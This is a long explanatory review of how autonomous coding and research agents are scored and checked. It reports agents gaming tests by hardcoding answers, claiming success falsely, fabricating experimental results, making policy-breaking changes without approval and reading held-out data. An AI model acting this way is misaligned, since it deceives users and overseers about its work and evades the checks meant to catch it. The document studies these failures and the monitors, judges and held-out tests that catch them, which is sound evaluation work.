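This is called the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that also covers changes with real effects. If a loop picks the best of K candidates using fresh test items, its measured gain exceeds the real one on average by

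(1 − h²) σ κ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences in quality, and κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. κ is about 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.25 for 50. If no candidate has a real effect, h² is zero and the apparent gain is all luck. If the candidates differ a lot in quality and the test is precise, h² is close to one and the overstatement almost disappears.

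A lucky score can also block real progress. Suppose the recorded best is 2.25 standard deviations too high, and the agent then finds a change with a real gain of one standard deviation. The new version also needs a lucky score to beat the record, so its chance is only about 11%, compared with 84% if the record were accurate. Hu and Tang call this possible effect "lock-in", although their experiments do not isolate it. It would make a search appear to have reached a plateau while useful changes remain.

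Hu and Tang measured the overstatement in loops where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type or solving school mathematics problems. Each loop used the same small set of test items throughout to choose between rewrites. With 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. This is consistent with random error, which should fall to about a quarter with 16 times as many items.

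The overstatement was worst relative to real progress when the starting instruction was already good. In one experiment, loops with 16 items reported gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one task and did not change on the other. An agent set to stop at a ten-point gain would have stopped on both tasks without improving held-out accuracy.

### What repeated runs and a fresh test repair

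Averaging several runs of each change reduces the random error. With four runs, the standard deviation halves, so in the example of 50 useless changes, the overstatement falls from 2.25 to about 1.1 of the original standard deviations. But the loop still keeps about 3.5 of the 50 changes, because their averages still differ by chance. To keep fewer, the loop must also require a minimum gain. Four runs also take four times as long as one, which would cut autoresearch from about 100 changes a night to 25.

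Repeating the training runs also can't show whether a change scores well just because it happens to suit the particular validation text. Such a change will score well in every run, so only new test cases can reveal the problem.

A final test uses cases that played no part in the search. Nobody selected the final version for its score on these cases, so that score is as likely to be too low as too high. Hu and Tang scored both the starting instruction and the current one on 64 unused items. This used a tenth of the resources the search did and removed the average bias in the reported gain. The typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still about as large as many of the gains. Detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items. The test also works only once, because if the agent resumes work after a poor result and then tests on the same items again, they have become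 part of the search.

A fresh test corrects the reported result but doesn't improve the work. Hu and Tang tried stricter rules for accepting changes, but none beat the simple rule over whole runs. A standard significance test rejected so many good changes that it lost 7 to 12 points of real gain on one task.

In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a language model spent 200 rounds proposing changes to a program that predicts types of forest cover. Every round used the same 2,000 test examples. Keeping the best-scoring version each time led to about 390 accepted changes over 30 runs, but 75 of these (19%) brought no improvement on 50,000 held-out examples.

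Under REUSE, the model receives only a pass or fail result for each change, so it learns little about the test examples that it could exploit. REUSE also spreads a fixed error budget over every comparison the search could make, so later changes need stronger evidence. It accepted about 96 changes, none of them falsely. However, the final programs improved by nearly the same amount on average, 7.02 percentage points under REUSE and 7.04 under the simple rule. False acceptances did little damage to the final program in this experiment because enough of the accepted changes were real improvements. They would matter more to someone who reads the log as a list of discoveries, or who takes the latest acceptance as a sign that the search should continue.

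### Fifty runs with a transient peak

Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* shows several of these problems in one search. Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, applied autoresearch to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. An agent running Claude Opus 4.7 had 50 attempts of about ten minutes each to improve the training of a small model, SmolLM2-360M. Five failed before the agent started, so 45 took place.

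The score was the share of held-out pairs on which the trained model's preference agreed with the label. An untrained model scores 0.500 by construction, and the default training recipe scored 0.464. Run 18 scored 0.508, the only result above 0.500 in the search. The agent tried to recover that result in run 29, but training became unstable and the score was 0.454. The final version scored 0.492, which is worse than the untrained model.

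The loop based each decision on a single run, which could not show whether the peak was real. A threshold rule that stopped as soon as training beat the untrained model would have ended the search at run 18, with a result the agent could not reproduce. The loop also lost its best score because, according to Prolific, later changes had only to beat the step immediately before them, and the score drifted back below 0.500. A rule requiring each change to beat the best score so far would have kept the version from run 18, but a possibly lucky 0.508 would have blocked every later change.

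Prolific then asked the same model, in an ordinary conversation, to review the 50 experiments and propose something new. The model suggested training a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA, on only the clearest preference pairs. This scored 0.628, and a variant with more added weights scored 0.648. The agent had mentioned LoRA early in the original search but never tried it. The plateau near 0.49 meant only that one kind of change had stopped helping. A rule that ends a search at a plateau could first prompt the agent to try a different kind of change, although one conversation is weak evidence that this generally works.

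Finally, about 300 people compared answers from the five models without knowing which model had written them, making 1,507 comparisons in all:

| Training recipe | Score | Wins against the untrained model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A: the default | 0.464 | 52.7% (44.2–61.0) |
| B: the loop's final version | 0.492 | 52.1% (43.2–60.8) |
| C: LoRA with filtered data | 0.628 | 66.4% (57.6–74.2) |
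| D: the same with more added weights | 0.648 | 59.7% (50.9–67.9) |

The judges clearly preferred recipes C and D to the untrained model. For A and B, the results are consistent with no preference, so eight hours of autonomous search produced no improvement that people could detect. Both had scored worse than the untrained model, but the scores and the judges' preferences are not directly comparable, because Prolific retrained all four recipes for longer before showing their answers to the judges.

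Prolific reports a rank correlation of 0.80 between the score and the judges' overall ranking of the four recipes. With only four items, a random ordering would do at least as well one time in six. The score ranks D first, while the judges' overall ranking puts C first. D beat C in 52.1% of direct comparisons, which is too small a margin to show which is better. The score was good enough to separate the LoRA recipes from the others, but choosing between C and D would need more human comparisons.

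## When a good score does not mean good work

Repeating a measurement reduces the effect of luck on a score, but some poor work scores well every time. The agent may have memorised the test's answers, an average may hide damage to one part of the work, or the test may check less than the user asked for.

### Memorising the test

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) ran an autoresearch loop on a real product, a Telegram bot that helps people memorise the Quran. The bot receives an automatic transcript of someone's recitation. Before it can look for mistakes, it has to work out which verses the person recited and which words belong to each verse. The transcripts contain recognition errors, and the bot should reject the few recordings that contain no recitation.

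The agents had to write this software, starting from a blank program that rejected everything. Their score was the sum of three error rates, for identifying verses, dividing up the words and rejecting recordings without recitation, so lower was better. The blank program scored 2.0. Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.8) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) each made three runs of up to 30 experiments or one hour.

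Codex's average final score of 0.007 was about ten times better than Claude Code's 0.078, although all six programs used much the same method. They matched short word sequences to find the right chapter, then aligned the transcript with its verses. Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, called the remaining errors "structurally unwinnable" and refused to add special cases for single recordings. After 13 experiments, Codex was only modestly ahead, at 0.026 to 0.044.

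Codex gained the rest of its lead later, largely by memorising answers. One of its programs maps the garbled transcript of one recording to the correct verse number. The three Codex programs have 19, 39 and 41 verse numbers written into the code, while the Claude Code programs have none. The Codex counts could include some legitimate constants, such as chapter boundaries.

The harness made memorising easy because it scored the agents on the same 258 recordings they were working with, and its failure reports printed the expected verse numbers for each recording a program got wrong. The instructions didn't prohibit copying them. Two of the Codex programs scored better than the official answers, which would have scored 0.008 because two of the labels were inconsistent.

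Other coding tasks show the same behaviour. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Codex had to write a C compiler and instead produced a 2,900-line table of stored outputs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search loop chose it over a real compiler that had passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Faulty tests can also encourage memorising. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that Codex hardcoded answers to four of nine problems with faulty tests, but to only one of 145 other problems. The faulty tests were mostly ones that rejected valid solutions.

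### What changed when memorising stopped paying

Askarbekuly and colleagues then repeated their comparison with four changes to the harness:

- They gave the agents 151 of the recordings and kept the other 107 for a final test.
- They removed the expected verse numbers from the failure report.
- They told both agents that a held-out test existed and that memorised answers would not help on it.
- They ran each agent in a fresh copy of the project, without access to files from other runs.

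This time, Codex wrote no verse numbers into its code. The researchers made all four changes at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered. The paper's conclusion credits "one paragraph of disclosure", but according to its analysis, disclosure alone should explain only part of the effect. The held-out test made memorising useless, and the shorter failure report removed the answers Codex had been copying.

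| Average error (lower is better) | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness, recordings the agent worked with | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| New harness, recordings the agent worked with | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| New harness, held-out recordings, full score | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| New harness, held-out recordings, verses and words only | 0.121 | 0.085 |

The researchers had expected Codex's programs to do badly on new recordings. They did badly on the full score, but only because one program accepted a recording that contained no recitation. The held-out set had just two such recordings, so this one mistake added 0.5 to that program's score. Codex was better and more consistent than Claude Code at identifying verses and dividing up the words.

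An agent that exploits a weak test may also write the better general solution under a sound test. But the held-out results don't show that the programs with memorised answers were good solutions, because Codex wrote new programs for the new harness and the original ones had no held-out test. Three runs per agent on one task are also too few to show much about how Codex and Claude Code compare in general.

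### Averages that hide damage

The same rare error distorts another comparison in the study. The bot's existing software, built by people over several months, scored 0.760 on the held-out recordings. The best agent-written program, which has since replaced the old software, scored 0.079. These scores make the new program appear about ten times better, but 0.5 of the old software's score came from accepting one of the two recordings that contained no recitation. On verses and words alone, the new program was about three times better.

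A score that adds up several errors can exaggerate a rare one, while an average over many parts can make a serious error almost invisible. Suppose a score averages ten equally weighted regions. If a change improves nine of them by 0.01 each and worsens the tenth by 0.09, the average stays the same.

Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, found an example of this in the Ecosystem Demography model, a simulation of the world's ecosystems. They asked an agent running GPT-5.5 to improve the part that predicts how much land burns. The model predicted too much fire in several regions where little burns, so the obvious fix was to add a term that lowers predicted burning. But the same term can lower the prediction for boreal forests, which do burn. The agent could use inputs such as dryness, rainfall and temperature, but it could not exempt the boreal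 forests by name or coordinates.

In one run, the agent produced two versions of the same idea, one tuned more aggressively than the other. The aggressive version scored slightly better globally (0.6774 versus 0.6767), but it lowered the score for boreal regions by 0.086, compared with only 0.004 for the gentler version. A loop that keeps the best global score would have kept the aggressive version despite its much larger drop in boreal regions.

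Srinivasan and Paragiri say the score pointed the wrong way. That seems a little too strong, since they also say a difference of 0.0007 is within the noise, which makes it too small to show which version was better. More runs might have shown which version had the higher average, but not that one of them was unacceptable in boreal forests.

### An audit from outside the agent

To catch such cases, Srinivasan and Paragiri require an audit of every serious candidate. The audit records where the change helps, where it does harm and what stays the same. It must also identify a permitted input that separates the helped areas from the harmed ones, and test whether it does. The agent could then use that input to repair one group without damaging the other.

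The audit then gives the candidate one of five labels. A "score winner" has the best average but fails the regional test, while a "defended candidate" does well on both. A "tradeoff" improves one region by making another worse. The other two labels are for failures that rule out a line of search and for shortcuts that break the rules.

A monitoring program outside the agent enforces the audit. It starts the agent, controls its terminal and waits until an evaluation has finished and the result files have stopped changing. It then sends a summary of the evidence to a judge, a separate language model call. The judge chooses a label and recommends whether to intervene. The monitor can do nothing, send the agent a correction or tell it to continue. Only the monitor can record the run as finished, so the agent's final report does not end the run.

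In the fire-model run, the judge rejected the aggressive version because of the boreal regions, and the gentler one was accepted. The monitor also stopped two runs from ending early. In one, it made the agent try combinations of changes the agent had skipped, but none of them replaced the original model. In the other, the agent tried to stop with a candidate whose score was within noise of the original model's, and the monitor required more work.

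This is thin evidence for the audit. Srinivasan and Paragiri say that their clearest case is a single certified run, and they don't report how often the monitor improves a result or reopens a run unnecessarily. The judge also used the same model as the agent, so the two may miss the same errors. The agent's basic instructions already required regional checks, but an agent working without the monitor still damaged the boreal regions, which favours leaving the decision to something outside the agent. But the study did not test whether a simple limit on regional losses would have worked just as well.

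### Tests narrower than the request

A test can also measure everything it covers correctly and still leave out something the user wanted. METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that passed a benchmark's tests, which gives an idea of how much tests can miss.

For that study, four maintainers from three software projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for 95 issues, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that their projects had already merged, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore measured the agents against that 68% instead of 100%. Even so, the agents' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than their adjusted test pass rate.

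The maintainers rejected some fixes for poor code quality, such as verbose code or a failure to follow the project's standards. They rejected others for breaking other code or not solving the reported problem. Better tests could catch many of these functional failures, but maintainability is much harder to test. The opposite error, in which a valid fix fails the tests, was rare. In a small sample of failed fixes covering 27 issues, the maintainers found a valid fix for only one issue.

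The review differed from normal practice in ways that could affect the result in either direction. The maintainers could not run their projects' usual automated checks, which made it harder to judge a fix. They also ignored missing tests, which favoured the agents.

OpenAI says in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that the benchmark is also increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen its problems or solutions during training. A newer model that passes may have memorised the fix, and the benchmark's tests are still narrower than a maintainer's review.

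### Right-looking actions, wrong records

Many office tasks involve changing a record, so a program can check directly whether the agent did it. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty.

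ThinkingBox is a test environment for such tasks. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) used it to test 18 models on 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. The companies and their records are fictional. Every model attempted each task 20 times. In each attempt, the agent talks to a simulated user and uses tools to change records. A program then compares the final database with the one the task requires, and the attempt fails if any change is wrong, missing or extra.

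For 12 of the models, Li and colleagues also calculated how many failed attempts would have looked successful to a weaker check. There were 79,853 failures, so the percentages below are false acceptance rates:

| What the weaker check requires | Failed attempts it would accept |
|---|---|
| A closing message that signals completion and asks no question | 84.9% |
| The same, and at least one tool call that changes records | 80.9% |
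| All of that, and no explicit error in the last tool response | 67.2% |

Of the failed attempts, 77.6% left a wrong value in a field of the final database, 43.3% made a change that the task did not call for, and 25.4% missed a required change. Many had more than one of these faults.

On average across 14 models, about 80% of failures involved a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search from which the agent did not recover, though the problem was often not in the last tool response. In one attempt, an agent tried to upgrade a bank employee's read-only access and received an error saying that the employee already had access. It then told the employee that it had made the upgrade. A check of every tool response could have flagged this attempt. In only about 10% of failures, the agent changed a record with no such unresolved problem but still left the database in the wrong state.

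ThinkingBox also shows how an average success rate can hide an agent's unreliability. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 passed almost the same share of their attempts, 58.3% and 57.4%. But GPT-6 Astra passed 231 tasks in all 20 attempts, while Kimi-K3 did so for only 68. Kimi-K3 passed more tasks at least once, 476 compared with 360. It may be the better choice if a person checks every result and can ask for another attempt, but GPT-6 Astra is safer if nobody checks.

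### Repairing the score

People who favour scores can fairly reply that these are examples of bad scores, and that better ones are available. They can hold out tests, set limits on the parts of an average, and check the final state instead of the agent's message. Each remedy works mainly against one of the faults:

| Remedy | Does it cure memorising? | Does it cure averages that hide damage? | Does it cure tests that are too narrow? |
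|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Yes, if the agent cannot reach them | No, because a new average can hide the same damage | Only where they cover more than the visible tests |
| Limits on each part | No | Yes, for the parts that someone listed | Only if a limit covers the missing requirement |
| A check of the final state | Not if the agent can copy the expected state | Yes, if one wrong record fails the task | Yes, for requirements that appear in the records |

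Agents evaluated with held-out tests need to be isolated from those tests and from each other's work. In an early attempt at the second Quran experiment, a Codex run used the project's shared version history to read an unfinished Claude Code solution. A Claude Code run had also started in a folder where the held-out file was visible. Askarbekuly and colleagues discarded both runs and moved to fresh copies of the project, because the agents had broken no explicit rule and would probably use any information they could reach.

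New test cases drawn from the same source as the visible ones can also have the same gaps. Gabor and colleagues found that three Claude Code solutions to an EvilGenie problem relied on a shortcut but passed both the visible and the held-out tests, because the problem's test cases were poorly distributed. SpecBench designs its hidden tests to be broader than its visible ones. For a database program, the visible tests check features one at a time, while the hidden tests combine them. Most of the failures this exposed came from features that did not work together, and deliberate exploits like the stored compiler outputs were rare.

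Giving the agent broader tests has also had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added combinations of features to the visible tests, the gap between visible and hidden test results fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on a database task, but grew by 25 points on the C compiler task. They suggest that broader tests help an agent that can do the work but has no sign that it's missing something. An agent that finds the work too hard may only fit its code to the added tests.

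Limits on each part would have worked well in the fire-model run. A rule that no region may lose more than 0.02 would have rejected the aggressive version, in which two boreal regions lost about 0.10 and 0.07, and accepted the gentler one. But each added limit raises the chance of rejecting good work by accident. Suppose there are 20 regions, and random variation gives a harmless change a 2.5% chance of breaking the limit in each. If the regions vary independently, the chance that it breaks at least one limit is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Looser limits would reduce this chance but miss smaller losses, and repeated measurements would reduce it but take more resources for each candidate. Limits also don't protect a region or group of users that nobody thought to measure separately.

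Maintainers' judgments are harder to turn into a score. AI Beat (2026) describes one attempt, the FrontierCode benchmark from the company Cognition. More than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours each on its tasks and wrote grading criteria that cover more than correct behaviour, such as whether a change could cause regressions. These criteria may bring the score closer to a real decision to merge, but few teams could spend that much time on them for an ordinary task.

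Checks of the final state provide the strongest evidence for better scores. Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* describes a task in which a traveller wants to swap a hotel suite for a cheaper room. Company policy requires a manager's approval for the swap. Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, refunded money and marked the support ticket as solved. The check could detect this because the booking should have stayed unchanged.

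Microsoft then trained the model on tasks from outside the benchmark, using the same kind of check as the reward. The trained model left the booking alone in all 20 attempts. Across the benchmark, the number of tasks the model passed in every attempt rose from 38 to 107. So optimising a score can improve the work itself if the score closely matches what the user wants.

Someone still has to specify the correct final state in advance. ThinkingBox leaves out tasks with several defensible results, though such tasks are common in real work. For 477 of its 507 tasks, the check also doesn't cover what the agent tells the user, so an agent could make the right change, describe it wrongly and still pass. Microsoft acknowledges that such a check rewards only what it specifies. If it specifies only the final records, an agent that reaches the correct result by forbidden steps will pass.

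## Analysis of the run after it ends

Post-run analysis takes place after the agent has stopped. Suppose an airline's agent tells a customer that it has refunded $686 to her card, but the airline's database contains no refund. There are three ways to discover this:

- Inspect the resulting state. A query of the database shows that no refund exists. This is the most direct evidence of the outcome, but someone has to know what the correct state is, and the state doesn't show how the agent got there.
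- Read the run record. A person or a language model looks for the tool call that should have issued the refund and finds an error, or no call at all. The record also shows skipped steps and false statements, but a complete-looking record can still end in the wrong outcome.
- Classify the record statistically. A program compares the record's wording and tool calls with those of past runs whose outcomes are known. This is fast and cheap, but it yields only a probability and no direct evidence about this refund.

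ThinkingBox's database comparison is an example of the first method, and OverclaimBench's check of which files an agent had opened is an example of the second.

### False successes in customer service

Laksh Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* compares the second and third methods, using the final state as the answer key. It analyzes 9,876 public runs by eight model families on tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service at an airline, a shop and a telecom company. A run passes if its final state matches the one the task requires; 8,146 runs passed and 1,730 failed.

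Advani sorted the failures by their closing messages. Phrases like "successfully" or "has been" counted as claims of success, and phrases like "I cannot" counted as honest admissions of failure. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. The sorting matched human labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and about 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom. The simulated customer in telecom can check the state independently, which may discourage false claims. But telecom is the only such domain in the study and had just 15 false successes, so another difference between the domains could be responsible. The share also varied widely by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen often reasoned about why an action should have worked without checking whether it had.

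The study also covers AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps such as email, payments and shopping. AppWorld agents write "success" or "fail" in a status field, so nobody has to interpret their wording. In 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a status, the agent had reported success. This figure leaves out agents that stopped without writing a status and two agent designs that never write "fail". The agents used GPT-4o and other models of its generation, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents.

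### A word counter against language-model judges

Advani then asked five language models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, to judge whether the agent had completed its task in 295 of the tau2-bench records. Each model did this under five conditions, including reading the record without its closing message and going through a checklist first.

The study measures accuracy by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, counting a tie as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

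The best result from any judge was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message. The same model scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, including the expected actions.

A much simpler program did better. It counts single words and pairs of adjacent words, and learns from labelled runs which of them are associated with false success. On tasks absent from its training data, it reached an AUROC of about 0.83. It takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

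An operator could use such a classifier to choose runs for human review. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were wrong. Suppose 70 of 1,000 apparently successful runs are false successes, which is about the rate in this study. The classifier flags 100 runs, including 50 of the 70. If people review all 100, the other 900 contain 20 false successes, so the error rate falls from 7% to about 2%.

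The best judge caught only 13% of false successes at the same flag rate, but this comparison exaggerates the classifier's advantage. The reported figures imply that about 7% of the classifier's test runs were false successes, compared with about 45% of the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of all runs can catch only 22% of them. AUROC doesn't depend on this share, so it gives a fairer comparison, and the classifier still scores clearly higher, at 0.83 against the judge's 0.64.

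The AppWorld results, 0.95 for the classifier and 0.54 for the best judge, are weaker evidence than they appear because the test included no successful runs. It measured how well each method separated failed runs that claimed success from failed runs that admitted failure, a difference the status field already records. A perfect judge would mark both groups as failed and score 0.5. The classifier did find a real pattern, since agents that falsely claimed success had mostly read data without changing anything, but the test doesn't show that it could tell false claims of success from true ones.

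### Why the judges did badly

Advani's explanation is that judges trust confident language. Among failed tau2-bench runs, three judges scored those that ended with a confident message 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those that ended by admitting failure. Confident language can't be the whole explanation, because removing the closing message helped only a little.

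Another likely reason is that the judges had no access to the final database. A refund of the wrong amount looks much like a correct one in the record, unless the judge works out the right amount from the airline's policy. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no better when given the task specification, which listed the expected actions, so missing information doesn't fully explain the failure either.

Like the judges, the classifier had no access to the database. It learned which kinds of conversation tend to end badly, so it works only when new runs resemble old ones. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC was at most about 0.7. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples each of true and false successes from the new domain raised this to between 0.79 and 0.83. If 7% of apparently successful runs are false successes, finding 50 to 100 of them means checking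 the true outcome of roughly 700 to 1,400 runs.

The judges in this study are also old, and a stronger model might do much better. A more recent experiment, *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), used even weaker models, but it shows how much a judge's results depend on what it sees and what instructions it gets. The experiment simulated a support desk with a fixed procedure: verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, refund or escalate, and reply. A script that follows this procedure produced correct runs, and a program then planted one fault in each of 300 copies, such as a refund without the eligibility check. Each faulty run can be compared with the correct version of the same run, which helps show whether a judge detects the fault or tends to flag that kind of case anyway.

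Four of the six fault types leave the reply to the customer unchanged. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, shown only the request and the reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. It flagged the matching runs without the fault equally often because the text it read was identical, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from clean ones. When the same model saw every step and was instructed to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 clean runs.

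The model still did badly at checking the reply itself. One type of fault added an invented promise to the customer, using one of four wordings. The model caught one wording every time but caught the other three in only one of 42 cases. A smaller Llama model given the same step-by-step instructions was useless because it flagged every clean run.

These planted faults are missing or wrong steps in a short procedure, which are easier to spot than a wrong outcome after a long conversation. A checker with eight fixed rules and no language model also caught every fault of four types, with no false alarms. 100 clean runs are too few to establish a very low false rejection rate. The true rate could be as high as 3.6%. Mohammadi calculates that at that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, only 55% of flags would be correct.

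### Successes that broke the rules

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often agents achieve "corrupt success", meaning that they leave the database in the right state but break the company's rules or misinform the customer along the way. They tested three models on the airline and retail tasks of tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, with four attempts per task. GPT-5 then used the company's policy and the task's expected outcome to check each record for six kinds of fault: breaking the policy, misstating the policy, misreporting data, making claims that did not match the agent's actions, ignoring the user's wishes and leaving questions unanswered.

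Between 27% and 78% of the runs that passed the benchmark had at least one of these faults. The table shows how far success rates fall if such runs no longer count:

| Model | Retail: passed | Retail: passed without a fault | Airline: passed | Airline: passed without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

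In one airline run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but transferred her to a human with a note calling her a Gold member. The run passed because the task required only that the agent look up the profile and leave the database unchanged. In another run, Kimi-K2-Thinking rebooked a passenger on the correct flight but told him it left at 5 p.m. instead of 11 p.m. The database was correct in both cases, so the errors appear only in the record of the conversation.

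Reading the record also exposed a fault in the benchmark. A customer who couldn't cancel or change her ticket agreed to buy a new one, which the policy allowed. The simulation happened to end before GPT-5 could make the booking, so the run passed. If the booking had gone through, the run would have failed, because the state check required the database to stay unchanged.

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that the judge had marked as corrupt successes and confirmed about 95% of them. The judge was therefore usually right when it marked a run, but this check does not measure how many faults it missed. The judge was also the same model as one of the agents. The 27% to 78% range gives equal weight to faults of very different severity, such as a misstatement about free baggage and an unauthorised refund.

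This judge seems far more reliable than Advani's judges, probably because its task was different. The profile and the note to the colleague contradict each other within the record, so a careful reader can find the fault without access to the database. Advani's judges had to determine whether the outcome was right, and the record often doesn't show that.

### Research papers and the logs behind them

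The record matters even more when the agent's product is a persuasive document. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had AI systems carry out machine-learning research and write papers about it. Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, performed the experiments for ten of the tasks. In eight of them, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data rather than the experiments described.

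A language-model judge with access to the code and execution logs identified these cases. Human experts, who mostly read only the papers, also caught some of them, but they had to rely on spotting implausible numbers. One noticed that a paper reported a score of 0.65 for random sampling, which should score close to 0.5. That expert would have had no reason to suspect a fabricated result of 0.51.

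The logs also show that the agent typically fabricated results when an experiment crashed or a required software package was missing, generating simulated results to fill the gap. It did this even when explicitly told not to fabricate results. Ten tasks and one early-2025 model are not enough to estimate how common this is today, but they show why a finished paper is poor evidence that the work it describes was done.

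Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much logs and code help in detecting flaws in automated research. They looked for four flaws: choosing benchmarks that are too easy, letting test data leak into training, choosing misleading metrics, and running many experiments but reporting only the one with the best test result. For each flaw, they assembled 200 projects by two automated research systems, and half of the projects had the flaw. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every project twice, first from the paper alone and then from the paper, logs and code.

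With the paper alone, the model was right 51% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. With the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time. The two error rates show where it improved:

| Flaw | Flawed projects accepted: paper alone | Flawed projects accepted: with logs and code | Sound projects rejected: paper alone | Sound projects rejected: with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 33% | 13% | 52% | 42% |
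| Leaked test data | 53% | 17% | 56% | 22% |
| Misleading metrics | 58% | 24% | 44% | 29% |
| Only the best result reported | 68% | 33% | 25% | 27% |
| Overall | 53% | 22% | 44% | 30% |

Part of this gain comes from the study's design. Data leakage was rare or absent in the original projects, so Luo and colleagues planted it by editing the code and the logs. A reader of the paper alone probably had little chance of finding it. But the same is true of real leakage that a paper doesn't mention. In one of the team's test runs, a system evaluated its method on a synthetic dataset it had made and didn't disclose this in its paper.

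Even with the logs and code, a 30% false rejection rate is too high for automatic decisions. If 10 of 100 projects were flawed, the model would flag about 8 of them along with 27 of the 90 sound ones, so more than three quarters of the flagged projects would be sound. The model could still help a person decide which projects to examine first.

Some errors are hard to see even in a complete record. Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AGON*, list 22 kinds of failure they met while using a system that runs many research projects in parallel. They consider ten of these invisible without a human scientist's judgment, including overlooked anomalies and plausible but wrong explanations of a result. They base this classification on their experience with one system, not on a controlled test. If they are right, more logs won't help with these ten kinds of failure, because the AI reviewer doesn't recognise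 the evidence already in the record.

### Finding early and late stops in the record

Records can also show that an agent stopped at the wrong time. Bi and colleagues, whose list of agent failures includes stopping too early and too late, built a program called AgentScope to find such failures automatically. It first converts the record into a series of steps, each with a purpose, an action and an outcome. It then applies a separate rule for each kind of failure, usually by putting a narrow question to a language model. Three of the rules concern stopping:

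- For premature termination, the program extracts the conditions for finishing from the agent's instructions and asks whether the last output meets them.
- For late stopping, it finds the agent's final answer and looks for any reasoning or tool calls after it.
- For loops, it compares each group of consecutive steps with the next group and asks whether the second repeats the first without progress.

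When several rules report a failure, the program selects the one that best explains the bad result.

To test AgentScope, Bi and colleagues planted a failure that ruined the outcome in each of 303 records of successful runs. Depending on the underlying model, AgentScope found the exact step where the failure occurred in 28% to 35% of the records. Language models without the rules found it in 1% to 18%. With GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, AgentScope also named the right kind of failure in 42% to 46% of records, about twice as often as a plain judge. The newer GPT-5.1 found the right step only about one percentage point more often than GPT-4o.

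These figures cover all ten kinds of failure, not just the three that concern stopping. Every record in the test came from a failed run, so the results don't show how often the rules would wrongly flag a successful one. AgentScope may therefore be more useful for explaining a known failure than for deciding whether a task is complete.

The definitions of the stopping rules also leave gaps. The rule for premature termination checks the agent's output, so an agent that falsely reports every required item can pass. The rule for late stopping starts from a final answer, so it would miss the household agent that turned on the lamp and kept walking around the house without ever giving one.

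### Before or after commitment

Analysis can stop a bad result from taking effect if it happens before the result is committed, but later analysis can only trigger a repair. Depending on the task, a run may end before or after that point.

A coding agent usually works on a separate copy of the project, and its changes take effect only when someone merges them. This leaves time to analyze the run before the merge, even with the slower methods. AgentScope took from 25 seconds for a four-step record to about 12 minutes for a 120-step record, which is short compared with a run of several hours. If the analysis finds a fault, the agent can go back to work, as it did in the fire-model audit.

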